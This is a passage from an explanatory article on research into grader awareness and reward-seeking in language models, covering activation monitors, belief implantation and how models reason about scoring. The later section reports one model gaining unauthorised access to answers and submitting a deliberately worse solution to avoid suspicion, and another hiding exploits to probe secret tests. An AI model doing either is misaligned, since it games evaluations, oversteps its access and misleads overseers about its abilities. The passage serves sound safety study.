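Højmark and colleagues cite several 2026 findings that Anthropic obtained by studying its models' activations and published in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, internal representations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and this difference grew during training. Pushing the activations away from the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

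A model can be aware of a grader without working for its approval, just as a student may know that an exam will be marked and still write what they think is true. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, makes this distinction and describes Anthropic's findings as consistent with the trend it reports.

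Passages from the Fable 5 card, which a reader quoted in an online discussion with Højmark and colleagues, are more modest than the study's summary. The model's grader awareness appeared to be mostly a passive belief that someone would grade its work, though it sometimes seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. Suppressing the representation mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour. The representation was less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. When Anthropic made those environments look more like deployment, the model's coding habits changed considerably but its grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else was also causing the habits.

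Anthropic's work also bears on whether researchers can find a reward inside a model. Its sparse autoencoders failed to detect grader awareness. The company suggests that this is a complex concept, and that either the sparse autoencoders had no feature for it or the method of interpreting features missed it. Anthropic relied mainly on another kind of autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary language, and checked the results with linear probes.

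Models' actions give more direct evidence that they reason about or probe how their work will be scored. According to Højmark's study, the card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. These cases lack the o3 experiment's comparison, because nobody ran the same models with a different belief about the scoring.

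### Whether the method will keep working

Implanted beliefs about grading can reveal what a model aims for only if the model accepts them. The team searched about 80,000 samples for signs that a model suspected its new beliefs were planted, and found one. In that sample, a Redwood model wondered whether the information about grading might be "a red herring", but then followed it. The search could detect only doubts that a model wrote down.

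In the same online discussion, a reader asked whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained models to disbelieve such documents. One of the study's authors replied that training on fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which would detect claims that don't fit with their other knowledge. The author also thought developers could probably train today's models to recognise planted facts. A null result on a future model would then be ambiguous, because the gap would be small whether the model disbelieved the documents or its behaviour didn't depend on what it believed the grader rewards.
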